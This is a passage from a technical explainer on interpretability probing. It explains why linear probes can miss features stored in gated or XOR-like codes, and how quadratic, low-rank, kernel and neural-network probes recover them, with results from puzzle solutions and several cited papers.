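which is a linear function of country. When a is larger than b, as it is in the example, a − b·s is always positive. The sign of p is then simply the sign of food, and multiplying p by it gives |p|, the distance from zero. So the team that "undid the XOR" and the solver who squared the food projection both removed the same sign. One of them took the sign from food and the other got rid of it without needing to know food at all.

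The team also calls the code a *pure* XOR, which doesn't fit the other results. In a pure XOR, where a = 0, the squared projection would not predict country, but the squared food projection predicts it with an AUC of 0.976. Without the food term, a·g, the projection's sign would not indicate food either.

The same result counts against the simplest two-axis gated code, in which one axis represents food alone and the other represents the product of food and country. In that code, the projection onto the food axis would be +1 or −1 regardless of the country label, so its square would always be 1.

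### One axis or two

The single food axis and the two-dimensional bullseye are also compatible up to a point. Let t be +1 for positive sentiment and −1 for negative sentiment, and place each text at

(g(a − b·s), t(c − d·s))

where c and d are two more fixed numbers. Each coordinate is a magnitude code for country, with food as the gate of the first and sentiment as the gate of the second. If a and c are both 2 and b and d are both 1, the texts that mention a country lie at the four points (±1, ±1) and the others at (±3, ±3). The direction from the centre gives food and sentiment, and the distance gives country, as on the dartboard. Ignoring the second coordinate leaves the values −3, −1, +1 and +3 on the food axis. The one-axis code is then the bullseye viewed edge-on, which is also how the second-placed solver explains why a single learned coordinate did so well.

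The accounts differ on how much the second axis contributes. The degree-2 analysis suggests it contributes little, since the squared food projection alone did as well as the full probe on eight components. The XOR team also isolated a single coordinate, using Distributed Alignment Search, a method that looks for a part of the activations that, when swapped between two inputs, changes the output as if the feature had been swapped. They report that patching this one coordinate flips the network's output. But adding a second coordinate raised the compressed probe's accuracy from 94.7% to 97.3%. The network's own boundary is also a closed ellipse, whereas if only the food axis mattered, the region in which the network predicts "country" would be a strip between two parallel lines.

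The degree-2 probe also depends on more than the single axis in the solver's summary. Its second eigenvalue, −2.58, is negative too, so distance along the second axis also counts against "country". If the probe used the principal components on their original scale, its boundary in the plane of the two leading axes would be an ellipse about 1.8 times as long as it is wide, because √(8.47/2.58) ≈ 1.8. A long ellipse looks much like a strip near its middle, which may be why one axis seemed sufficient.

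The role of sentiment is less certain. On the dartboard, it is a second gate of the same kind as food. In the degree-2 analysis, however, its cosine with the dominant axis is only 0.33, slightly below the 0.38 for number, which is not on the dartboard. But this comparison uses only the dominant axis, and sentiment could lie mainly along the second.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the sentiment coordinate carries information about country. If d were zero, texts that mention a country would be closer to the centre along the food axis but not along the sentiment axis. They would then lie at steeper angles than the other texts, and any classifier with curved boundaries could predict country from their direction. But the classifier that used direction alone scored below 50%. A more direct test would be to square the projection onto the sentiment direction and check whether the result predicts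 country.

### How the network may have come to store country this way

One of the write-ups attributes the shared axis to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has room for by letting them share directions. The numbers don't support this well. Layer L has 64 neurons for eight features, and even the 11 that are regularly active could give each feature its own direction. A shortage of room also wouldn't explain why the network kept an excellent linear copy of country in 53 neurons that the ReLU then silenced for almost every text.

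The second-placed solver suspected that BlueDot had used adversarial training, in which a linear probe is trained to read country at layer L while the network is trained to make the probe fail. This would explain why the linear copy is intact before the ReLU, absent after it, and back again one layer later. Another solver described the training as ordinary. BlueDot's puzzle page doesn't settle this, saying only that the model was trained on short texts to predict the eight features. If ordinary training produced the code, similar codes might be common in other networks, but if BlueDot trained it in deliberately, the puzzle shows only that a network can store a feature this way and still use it accurately. People can produce such codes on purpose, since entrants trained their own networks with non-linear codes.

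The figures all come from entrants' own posts, which were not formally peer reviewed. But the entrants worked on the same published weights, and they agree on the main facts: country is the odd feature, a linear probe for it fails at layer L, and a simple non-linear operation recovers it. Unlike a researcher studying an ordinary network, they knew in advance from the puzzle that the network stored one of the eight features non-linearly, so nobody who saw the 0.487 had any reason to stop looking.

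## How does a degree-2 probe recover the feature?

The degree-2 probe that recovered country in *One axis and two features*, one of the published solutions to BlueDot's puzzle, is still a logistic regression, only with more inputs. Besides the activations themselves, it receives the square of every activation and the product of every pair, and it learns a weight for each. If a matrix A holds the weights on the squares and products, the score for an activation vector h is

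score = hᵀAh + wᵀh + b

Here hᵀAh is the sum of Aᵢⱼ·hᵢ·hⱼ over all i and j, and wᵀh is the weighted sum of an ordinary linear probe. The score is quadratic in the activations but linear in the weights, so training is still a convex problem. In the toy case of questions and statements, a single weight of −1 on the product h₁h₂ is enough to recover the feature.

The first step of training shows what such a probe responds to. If training starts with A and w at zero and with the best constant, it moves A in proportion to

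E[hhᵀ | yes] − E[hhᵀ | no]

which is the difference between the two groups' average squares and products. When the groups have equal means, this is the difference between their covariance matrices. A gated feature can leave the average of every activation unchanged and still alter how widely the activations vary, or which of them rise and fall together.

### Reading the matrix

A matrix with thousands of rows is too large to interpret entry by entry, but diagonalising it often reduces it to a few directions. The matrix has to be symmetric first. Logistic regression learns one weight for the product of activations i and j, so half of that weight goes into Aᵢⱼ and half into Aⱼᵢ. If A is not symmetric, replacing it with (A + Aᵀ)/2 makes it symmetric without changing any score.

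A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, e₁ to e_d, each with an eigenvalue λ. Using them as axes removes all the cross terms:

hᵀAh = λ₁(e₁·h)² + λ₂(e₂·h)² + … + λ_d(e_d·h)²

The linear part of the score shifts the centre. Let t be a text's projection onto one eigenvector and ω the projection of w onto it. Completing the square gives

λt² + ωt = λ(t + ω/2λ)² − ω²/4λ

so along this axis the probe measures squared distance from the point t = −ω/2λ. If λ is close to zero and ω is not, the axis is an ordinary linear direction.

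An eigenvalue's size shows how steeply the score changes along its axis, but the axis matters little if the activations hardly vary along it. A safer ranking uses how much λt² varies across real texts, where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the activation's projection onto the axis, or the AUC that each t² achieves alone. The signs of the eigenvalues for the few top-ranked axes then give the shape of the boundary.

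| Eigenvalues that matter | Where the "yes" texts lie | Code that produces this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, negative | Between two parallel planes | Magnitude code in which a small size means "yes" |
| One, positive | Outside two parallel planes | Magnitude code in which a large size means "yes" |
| Several, all negative | Inside a closed shell, such as an ellipse | Distance from a centre, as in the country bullseye |
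| One positive, one negative | In two opposite sectors of a saddle | Gated code on two axes |

The last step is to compare the eigenvectors with directions whose meaning is known, such as the weights of linear probes for other features. For country, this comparison was enough to interpret the dominant eigenvector, which had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the weights of the food probe.

For a saddle, the same comparison can mislead. In the two-axis gated code, the target is the product (u·h)(v·h), where u carries the gate. The matrix for this product has an eigenvalue of +½ along the diagonal u + v and one of −½ along the diagonal u − v. Both eigenvectors are at 45° to the gate's direction, so their cosines with a perfect gate probe are only 0.71. To recover the original directions, write the eigenvalues as λ₁ and −λ₂, and the projections onto their eigenvectors as p and q. Then factor the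 saddle:

λ₁p² − λ₂q² = (√λ₁·p + √λ₂·q)(√λ₁·p − √λ₂·q)

In the gated code, the two factors are u·h and v·h. One should match a linear probe for the gate, and the other gives the direction that encodes the target when the gate is held fixed.

The shape can also depend on how the researcher trained the probe. In a noise-free gated code, the squared projection onto the diagonal u + v separates the two groups as well as the full product does. The usual penalty on large weights favours spreading weight across both diagonals, which produces the saddle. A different penalty could produce a single axis from the same activations.

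Neuroscientists met the same failure in the visual cortex and solved it with the same mathematics. They show an animal random patterns and average the ones that came just before a neuron fired. This spike-triggered average gives a linear model of the cell, as *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* explains. But a complex cell responds to a bar at its preferred angle whether the bar is light or dark, so the patterns that excite it cancel in the average. Spike-triggered covariance instead compares how pairs of pixels vary together before spikes with how they vary together overall, and takes the eigenvectors of the difference. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* identified two significant eigenvectors in 17 of 26 complex cells recorded in cats. They were striped patterns with similar angles and widths, offset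 by about a quarter of a cycle, so the sum of their squared projections stays high wherever the light and dark stripes fall. Because eigenvalues from finite data are never exactly zero, *Neurons in the thalamic reticular nucleus* describes shuffling the spike times a thousand times to find the range of eigenvalues that chance produces. Shuffling a probe's labels gives the same check. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, warn that the original method is guaranteed to work only for Gaussian stimuli. Activations are rarely Gaussian, which is a reason to train the probe instead of stopping at the difference between covariance matrices.

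### When the gate is known

A researcher who suspects a particular gate can avoid products by training two within-context probes, one for each gate value. The researcher tests each probe on held-out texts from its own context, then on texts from the other context.

| AUC in own context | AUC after the swap | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Near 0 | The target's direction reverses with the gate |
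| High | Near 0.5 | The two contexts store the target in unrelated directions |
| High | High | The direction is the same, and an association between target and gate hid it from the pooled probe |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | This variable is not the gate, or the target is absent |

Accuracy would be a poor measure for the swap. In the magnitude code with sizes 1 and 3, the probe trained on g = +1 predicts "yes" when the projection is below 2. Every text with g = −1 has a negative projection, so the swapped probe predicts "yes" for all of them. Its accuracy on a balanced target is 50%, which looks as if the probe simply didn't transfer, but its AUC is 0 because it ranks every "no" text above every "yes" text.

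Comparing the two weight vectors directly is less reliable than swapping the probes. Training barely constrains the weights in directions where the activations hardly vary, so two probes that behave identically can have weight vectors with low cosine similarity.

The pair of linear probes has 2(d + 1) weights, about 10,000 for a vector with 5,120 entries. Each probe is trained on only part of the data, and someone has to guess which feature is the gate and label it. The puzzle had only seven candidates for country's gate, and *Solving the BlueDot puzzle* settled on food. In a language model, the gate may be a feature that nobody has thought to label.

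If a linear probe can read the gate from the same activations, the researcher can multiply that probe's score by the projection v·h. The result is a degree-2 probe with a single product, and it needs gate labels only during training. This approach may avoid having to fit a separate weight for every pair of activation coordinates, which a full degree-2 probe requires.

### The cost of every product

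A vector with d entries has d(d + 1)/2 squares and pairwise products. For the language model Qwen-14B, whose width is d = 5,120, there are 13,109,760 of them. Storing them for 10,000 texts at four bytes each would take about 520 gigabytes. The probe would also have more weights than texts, so it can easily overfit.

Lee and Kondor compared training times on Pythia, a family of small open language models. With d = 512, a linear probe for whether a word is singular or plural took 38 seconds to train, and the full degree-2 probe took 44 minutes. With d = 768, the full probe had 296,065 parameters and did not converge within their computing budget.

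One remedy is to project the activations onto their principal components before multiplying. Sixty-four components need only 2,144 inputs, counting the linear ones. The danger is that principal components are the directions of greatest variance, and a gate can have very little. Suppose the network stores

h = s·g·v + 0.1·g·u

together with other features that vary more than the last term. The gate's axis has a hundredth of the variance of the target's axis, so the projection may keep v and discard u. What remains is s·g, which on its own carries no information about s. A probe with all the products of the remaining components would then score at chance, and the failure would look just like the absence of the feature.

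Lee and Kondor's measurements show how much this kind of projection can lose, even for linearly stored features. In their largest Pythia model, a linear probe for singular and plural had a balanced accuracy of 0.929, while a degree-2 probe on 64 principal components reached 0.855. They also transferred linear probes between two artificial activation spaces through eight principal components. Balanced accuracy was 0.996 when the spaces held only the eight relevant dimensions and a little noise, but fell to 0.573 with 56 irrelevant dimensions added.

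The projection can instead be learned during training, as it was for the country bullseye in *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission*. Lee and Kondor build theirs from existing probes, by stacking the weights of 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and keeping the 29 dimensions that these weights effectively span. This keeps a gate that one of the probes already reads, however small the gate's variance, but can lose a gate that none of them reads.

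Another way to reduce the number of parameters is to keep the squares and drop the products of different activations, which leaves 2d + 1. The accuracy of this diagonal probe depends on how the features line up with the coordinates. In the toy case of questions and statements, h₁² and h₂² are both 1 for every text, so the diagonal probe scores at chance. Rotating the plane by 45° adds no information, but it puts the "yes" texts on one axis and the "no" texts on the other, so a diagonal probe can then classify every text correctly.

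A low-rank probe keeps the products but restricts their number. With R products, its score is

score = Σᵣ αᵣ(uᵣ·h + aᵣ)(vᵣ·h + cᵣ) + w·h + b

where the sum runs from r = 1 to R and training chooses all the directions. With one product and d = 5,120, the probe has 15,364 parameters, about 850 times fewer than the full one. The eigenvalues show how many products a code needs. A product of two projections contributes at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so a single product can express a saddle or a single squared axis. It cannot express a closed ellipse, which has two eigenvalues of the same sign and needs two products. A one-product probe on country could therefore use the food axis but not the whole bullseye.

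Limiting a degree-2 probe to one product makes its training non-convex. Lee and Kondor hid the width and height of rectangles in 64 noisy dimensions and trained probes to predict the area, which is width times height. A linear probe explained 85.3% of the variation in area, a one-product probe explained 98.4%, and the full degree-2 probe explained all of it. They attribute the one-product probe's shortfall to imperfect optimisation. They also tested probes on Pythia activations that they had reduced to 29 dimensions, using five tasks that combine grammatical features. The one-product and full probes both averaged an AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.978 for the diagonal probe and 0.969 for the linear one.

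### Why polynomials?

The diagonal probe's trouble with rotation is an example of a wider problem, which Lee and Kondor use to decide which kinds of probe are reasonable. They start from the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix, and may add constants, to get a score for each possible next token. Suppose two models give identical scores on every input. If the activation vectors span their whole space and the matrices have full rank, the two models' final activations can differ only by an invertible affine map, h′ = Mh + c, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the space. Since the models behave identically, their behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates, and Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should be able to express the same readout in both.

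A family of scores is shallow if every score in it is a weighted sum of functions from one fixed, finite list. It is affine-stable if, for every score f(h) in it, it also contains f(Mh + c) for every invertible M and every shift c. By their theorem, the only non-zero families of continuous functions with both properties are the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 gives the full quadratic probe.

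The proof uses shifts, stretches and mixtures of coordinates in turn. A family that contains a function and its shifted copies also contains the differences between them. Because the family has finitely many dimensions, it also contains the derivatives that these differences lead to. Only polynomials, exponentials, and sums of their products allow this (sines and cosines are exponentials with complex exponents).

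Stretching then rules out the exponentials, because a family with eˣ would also need e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite list can produce them all. Mixing coordinates turns any term of the highest degree into every other term of that degree. For example, replacing h₁ with h₁ + t·h₂ in h₁² produces terms in h₁h₂ and h₂². Taking derivatives gives the terms of lower degree.

Between the linear and the full quadratic probe, there is therefore no hand-picked set of products that stays stable when the coordinates change. Lee and Kondor checked this by fitting two probes to a degree-2 target in 64 dimensions. One was the full quadratic probe, and the other used only the 50 products that correlated best with the target. They then changed the coordinates with 20 random affine maps. After an exact conversion of its weights, the full probe gave the same scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. The 50-product probe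 had an R² of −18.3, where always guessing the average would score 0. The test is harsh on the smaller probe, which was limited to its original 50 products and was not retrained.

Low-rank probes fall outside the theorem because the sum of two one-product probes usually needs two products. They are still stable, since a projection of Mh + c is a projection of h plus a constant. A neural-network probe with a fixed number of hidden neurons is also stable, because its first layer can absorb M and c. The definition of shallowness excludes neural-network probes, but the theorem doesn't show that they depend on the choice of coordinates, so a reader who prefers another definition can keep them.

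Lee and Kondor also derive the affine symmetry only for the final layer, and acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries. The theorem is a good reason to prefer the full quadratic family to a selection of squares or products, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a small neural network.

The choice of coordinates also limits how far we can trust the eigenvalues. An affine map replaces A with MᵀAM, which keeps the number of positive and negative eigenvalues, and so the difference between a shell and a saddle, but can change the eigenvalues' sizes and the angles between directions. Merely rescaling the activations before training could therefore change a cosine such as the one between country's main axis and the food probe.

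### From parity problems to grammar

More training data could not have helped the linear probe in Lee and Kondor's synthetic XOR test, because a product of two variables is not linear in any coordinates. Their circular parity problems show that each further degree can matter too. They place 2N points evenly around a circle and alternate the labels. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2(N − 1) times around the circle, but the labels change 2N times, so it cannot fit even the training points. A polynomial of degree N can fit them, because cos(Nθ) can be written as a degree-N polynomial in x and y, and it changes sign exactly 2N times. For N = 2, the points are the corners of a square in the XOR pattern, and cos(2θ) = x² − y² is a saddle.

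Lee and Kondor's main test on real language models used subject-verb agreement. A subject and a verb agree in number if both are singular or both are plural, so agreement is the opposite of XOR. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties of single words. They then trained a second classifier to decide whether a subject and a verb agree from the 30 probe scores for each word. The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the sentence. The AUCs were as follows.

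| Model | Linear | All squares and products | One product | Gain of one product over linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The one-product classifier is a special case of the full classifier, but it outperforms the full one, which overfits and reaches an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training pairs. On a harder target, the XOR of agreement and whether the verb is in the past tense, the one-product classifier beat the linear one by 16.3 to 18.9 points.

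The linear classifier scores well above chance, which would not happen with an exact XOR. An imbalance between singular and plural is a likely explanation. If 63% of both subjects and verbs were singular and the pairing were random, both words would be singular in three quarters of the agreeing pairs. Adding the two number scores would then give an AUC of about 0.75.

The gain also depends on knowing which features to multiply. Probes on the raw activations of the two words scored 20 to 32 points below the one-product classifier, even when they included products. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410m, a quadratic classifier with nine inputs, made from the number scores alone, had a balanced accuracy of 0.863, compared with 0.730 for a probe with 3,072 inputs from the raw activations. These experiments show that a product can combine features stored separately in the two words' activations.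 Since the words never appeared in the same sentence, the classifier must have computed their agreement itself.

Degree-2 terms do not help with every grammatical feature. In classifying single words as singular or plural, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.919 and the full degree-2 probe 0.917. For combinations of three properties, such as a singular noun that is also the subject, the linear classifier already had an AUC of at least 0.956, and degree 2 added between 0.2 and 2.0 points. Degree 3 added at most another 0.1 points.

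### Polynomial probes for harmful prompts

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use polynomials for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from a language model's activations. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms of increasing degree:

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

The degree k runs from 2 to 5, and each degree has 64 directions uₖᵣ. For k = 2, the inner sum is a low-rank version of hᵀAh that uses squared projections instead of products. Two squares can replace one product because (u·h)(v·h) = ¼[((u + v)·h)² − ((u − v)·h)²].

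Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so a user can stop after any degree and still have a usable classifier. The system can also stop automatically for easy prompts. It computes the linear score first and adds the next degree only if the predicted probability lies between a threshold τ and 1 − τ.

Oldfield and colleagues trained these classifiers on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The results below are F1 scores on the test prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The bilinear probe is a low-rank degree-2 probe whose matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

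| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe on all four models, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points, and on Llama the simpler bilinear probe does better still. The test set has about 1,700 prompts, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 10% for certain models on particular categories of harmful prompt. These models seem to store harmfulness mostly in linear form, with a small nonlinear component, and the linear probe never fails as it did on country.

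Oldfield and colleagues also show how to trace a decision to pairs of neurons, since each pair adds a known amount to the degree-2 score. For a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the most influential pairs they name added 0.005 each. The attribution is exact, but it explains little because the decision is spread over so many pairs, and they concede that the combinations have no obvious meaning to a person. Diagonalising the matrix of degree-2 weights might be more informative, because a code that occupies one or two directions can involve thousands of neurons.

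Stopping early is risky if a feature is gated. With a 70/30 gate, the linear probe outputs only 0.7 or 0.3. At τ = 0.4, the system treats both as confident and never computes the quadratic term that would correct the wrong answers. At τ = 0.2, it continues to degree 2 for every text. A perfectly balanced gate avoids this risk because the linear probe outputs 0.5 and the system always continues.

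## Why can kernel and neural-network probes miss the feature too?

A kernel probe is an obvious fallback when a linear probe scores at chance, because it can use every square and pairwise product of the entries in a 5,120-entry vector without computing any of them. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of training examples the probe needs, and a few thousand texts are usually too few for it to find a gated feature in a vector that wide. A neural-network probe can find the feature with fewer examples than a kernel probe, but it often still needs more than the researcher has.

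### The kernel trick

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes two activation vectors and returns a number for how similar they are. A kernel probe scores a new vector h by comparing it with every training example hⱼ:

score = Σⱼ αⱼ·k(h, hⱼ) + b

Training chooses one weight αⱼ per example, however long the vectors are. The degree-2 polynomial kernel is (1 + x·y)². With two activations it expands to

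(1 + x·y)² = 1 + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂

Each term multiplies something computed from x by the same thing computed from y. The kernel is therefore an ordinary dot product between two longer lists, and the list for x is

(1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂)

The last entry is the product that solves XOR. In the toy case of questions and statements, we set α to +1 for the two "yes" rows and −1 for the two "no" rows. When we add up the four comparisons, every term cancels except the last, which leaves a score of −8h₁h₂. This is +8 for texts that mention a country and −8 for the others.

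For 10,000 texts, the kernel probe needs a table of 100 million similarities, which takes about 400 megabytes instead of the 520 gigabytes needed to store the products. It can draw exactly the same boundaries as the full degree-2 probe.

The scale of the activations matters more for a polynomial kernel probe than for a linear one. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the kernel's linear terms by 100 and its squares and products by 10,000, so the usual penalty on large weights favours the squares and products much more strongly. Lee and Kondor's polynomial kernel probe explained all the variation in area on their rectangle problem, with 64 dimensions and 5,000 training examples. When they applied the fitted probe to affinely transformed copies of the same space without retraining, it did worse than always guessing the average.

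### The RBF kernel and its width

The most common kernel for probing is probably the radial basis function, or RBF:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The RBF kernel is 1 when its two input vectors are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its power series contains products of every degree, so with enough examples an RBF probe can learn a saddle, a bullseye or a product of three projections.

The number γ sets the kernel's width, and a bad choice of γ alone can reduce the probe to chance. If each text's vector has 5,120 independent activations with variance 1, the squared distance between two texts is about 10,240 and varies by only about 2% from pair to pair. With γ = 1, the similarity between any two different texts is e^(−10,240), which a computer rounds to zero, so every held-out text gets the same score. With γ = 1/5,120, the similarity is about 0.14 for nearly every pair, and the probe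 has to rely on small deviations from that value.

Distances also depend on how each activation is scaled. If one activation has a standard deviation a hundred times larger than the rest, it contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared distance as any other, and more than the other 5,119 combined. Standardising each activation prevents this. Dividing each vector by its length is another option. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) did this in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* before fitting an RBF probe with γ = 1. This keeps all squared distances between 0 and 4, but it can damage a magnitude code. If each vector consisted of a single projection, equal to ±1 or ±3, dividing by length would turn every value into ±1 and erase the target. In a real vector, other features also contribute to the length, so the damage is smaller.

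### A probe that learns its own directions

A kernel fixes what counts as similar before training starts. A neural-network probe with one hidden layer can learn which directions matter. With K hidden neurons, its score is

score = Σₖ vₖ·ReLU(wₖ·h + bₖ) + c

and training adjusts the directions wₖ along with everything else. Four neurons are enough for the two-axis gated code. Let p and q be the projections onto u and v. Two neurons compute |p + q|, two compute |p − q|, and the difference between these sizes is +2 for "yes" and −2 for "no". For d = 5,120, a probe with 64 hidden neurons has about 328,000 parameters, a fortieth of the number in the full degree-2 probe.

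A neural-network probe can need fewer examples than a kernel probe, but this depends on its first-layer weights changing appreciably during training. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, describe a "lazy" regime in which a very wide network, initialized with weights of a certain scale, learns while its first-layer weights stay almost constant. Such a network behaves like a kernel probe and needs as many examples.

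A gated feature also slows the start of training. A randomly chosen direction has a typical cosine of 1/√d with any particular direction, which is 0.125 for d = 64 and 0.014 for d = 5,120. Since the "yes" and "no" groups have equal means, no linear signal moves the neuron towards the right directions. Only the product term does, and its effect is roughly proportional to the small overlap the neuron already has with them. Validation loss can therefore stay flat at first before it falls. Martel and colleagues stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, a common rule that could end training during this plateau if the target were gated.

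Martel and colleagues report a case where the kernel and neural-network probes succeeded and the linear probe failed. The probes were trained to predict a sound's spectral centroid, roughly its average frequency, from vectors with 512 entries. On filtered white noise, the kernel probe had an R² of 1.00 and the neural network 0.98, while the linear probe's was below −1. I don't think this shows much about curved storage. A linear probe can get an R² of about 0 by outputting the average centroid for every input, so a value below −1 suggests that its training failed. The same kind of linear probe predicted the logarithm of the centroid with an R² of 0.97.

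### How many examples does a kernel need?

Suppose again that the d activations are independent with variance 1, and that the target s is the product of two of them. For two different texts, t = x·y/d is typically about 1/√d in size. Since t is small, a smooth kernel that depends on t is close to the start of its Taylor series:

k ≈ k(0) + k′(0)·t + ½k″(0)·t²

The RBF kernel also fits this description, because in high dimension all the vectors have nearly the same length. The squared term is smaller than the linear one by a factor of about √d. If the number of texts n is similar to d, the squared term varies too little to affect the fit, and its average only adds a constant. Each text's similarity to itself is much larger, but this adds the same amount to every diagonal entry of the table, which acts as a penalty on large weights. The kernel probe is then a regularised linear probe, so it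 scores at chance on a balanced gated feature.

We can also estimate how performance improves with n. Take a probe that uses only the products of different activations, of which there are D = d(d − 1)/2, and let it set each weight to the average of s times that product over the training texts. A polynomial kernel probe does roughly this when examples are scarce. The correct product gets a weight of 1. Every other product should get 0, but misses by about 1/√n, and together these D errors add noise with a standard deviation of √(D/n) to each score. The target itself moves the score by only ±1. If the noise is roughly normal,

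AUC ≈ Φ(√(2n/D))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Training texts | AUC for d = 64 | AUC for d = 5,120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.71 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.516 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.549 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.652 |

The feature in this table has no noise, because the product of two activations gives the target exactly. Even so, a probe on the wider vector is nearly at chance with 10,000 texts. An RBF probe would probably do no better, since it also has to learn that the linear terms are useless.

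Refinetti and colleagues analysed a noisy version of the problem. They place four clusters of points in D dimensions, with the centres in an XOR pattern in the first two dimensions and at zero in all the others, and add normal noise of equal size in every dimension. The difficulty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance of the centres from the origin divided by the noise in one dimension. They find that kernel methods beat chance only when this ratio is much larger than √D/N^(1/4), where N is the number of examples. Rearranged, this says

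N ≫ D² / (ratio)⁴

At a ratio of 4, a classifier that knows the four centres has an error rate of about 0.5%. For D = 5,120, a kernel probe would still need many more than 5,120²/4⁴ ≈ 102,000 examples. At a ratio of 1, it would need many more than 26 million examples for D = 5,120 and many more than 4,096 for D = 64.

A network with four hidden neurons nearly matched the error of the classifier that knows the centres, using a number of examples proportional to D instead of D². Adding neurons made training converge faster but didn't improve the final result. The analysis assumes that D tends to infinity and that each training step uses a new example. The paper gives no formal proof and doesn't determine the constant of proportionality. With ten examples per dimension, the network would need 640 texts for D = 64 and 51,200 for D = 5,120, more than many probing datasets contain.

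All these figures assume that activations vary equally in every direction, so the two relevant directions don't stand out. Real activations rarely vary this evenly. According to Refinetti and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues studied how structure in the data helps wide networks overcome the difficulty of high dimension, while kernel-like methods with random features don't benefit in the same way. A kernel does benefit if the relevant directions have the most variance, because they then dominate its measure of similarity. The BlueDot puzzle was easy in this respect because only about 11 neurons in layer L were regularly active. That leaves 66 squares and pairwise products, so a few hundred texts could be enough. If a gate has little variance, the kernel gives it little weight, and the table above is too optimistic.

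### What extra flexibility costs on real activations

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured this effect in six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The probes had to distinguish sentences about two demographic groups, such as men and women, in each of four categories: gender, race, religion and age. They also varied how many sentences contained a demographic word. When all of them did, linear probes had an AUC of 1.000 for every model and category. In the mixed datasets, the sentences without a demographic word were neutral and had random labels, so no probe could classify them better than chance.

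They then ran an RBF support vector machine and a one-hidden-layer network on the same data, in 72 settings with 300 sentences each.

| Probe | Median change in AUC from linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Settings where the probe detected the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Neural network | −0.015 | 4 | 53 of 72 |
| RBF | −0.068 | 0 | 46 of 72 |

The RBF probe missed 23 more features than the linear one, although a linear probe can read all of them when every sentence is marked. Many of these misses probably come from the settings where only 10% of sentences contained a demographic word. According to Hai and Li's theory, no probe can have an AUC above about 0.595 there, and their test requires about 0.577 to count as a detection, so a probe that falls only slightly short of the maximum can miss the feature.

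A non-linear probe had almost nothing to gain on these targets. Hai and Li prove that, in their idealised model of the data, the best linear probe is also the best probe of any kind. The experiment therefore measures only how much noise a probe's flexibility adds, not how often these probes would find a gated feature. But a probe that misses a linearly readable feature with 300 examples is unlikely to find a gated one of similar strength, because it must pick that feature out from many more candidate terms.

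Flexibility also hurt performance in Lee and Kondor's agreement tests, where the target does need a product. The full degree-2 classifier, with 1,891 weights, overfitted and scored 7 to 13 points below the one-product classifier, which has 184. Its gap between training and test scores was 5 to 11 times as large as the one-product classifier's. With only two inputs, the difference almost disappeared. On a task that combined a prompt's risk with whether the model refused, the full classifier had an AUC of 0.974 and the one-product classifier 0.976.

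The neural-network probe was even less reliable. On the 29-dimensional Pythia activations, it averaged an AUC of 0.848, well below even the linear probe. Across 20 retrainings, each after a random change of coordinates, its score had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.001 for the one-product probe. The network had only about as many parameters as the probes it was compared with, so a wider one might have trained more reliably.

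### When both probes are at chance

If an RBF probe and a neural-network probe both score at chance, the two results are not independent evidence, because irrelevant dimensions weaken both probes and researchers usually train them on the same few texts. The results are evidence against a strong, simple code in high-variance directions. They are only weak evidence against a code in low-variance directions of a wide vector, and no evidence against a feature whose gate lies outside the vector, since no probe of that vector could read it.

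Hai and Li recommend treating a probe like any other statistical test and asking how strong an effect it could have detected. For a gated feature, a researcher can find out by planting one in the same activations:

1. Keep the texts, activations, scaling, data split and training settings exactly as they were.
2. Give each text a random target s and a random gate g, each +1 or −1, so that all four combinations are equally common.
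3. Choose perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, and add δ(s·g·v + g·u) to each activation vector, where δ sets the strength.
4. Train the probe to predict s, and record its AUC on held-out texts.
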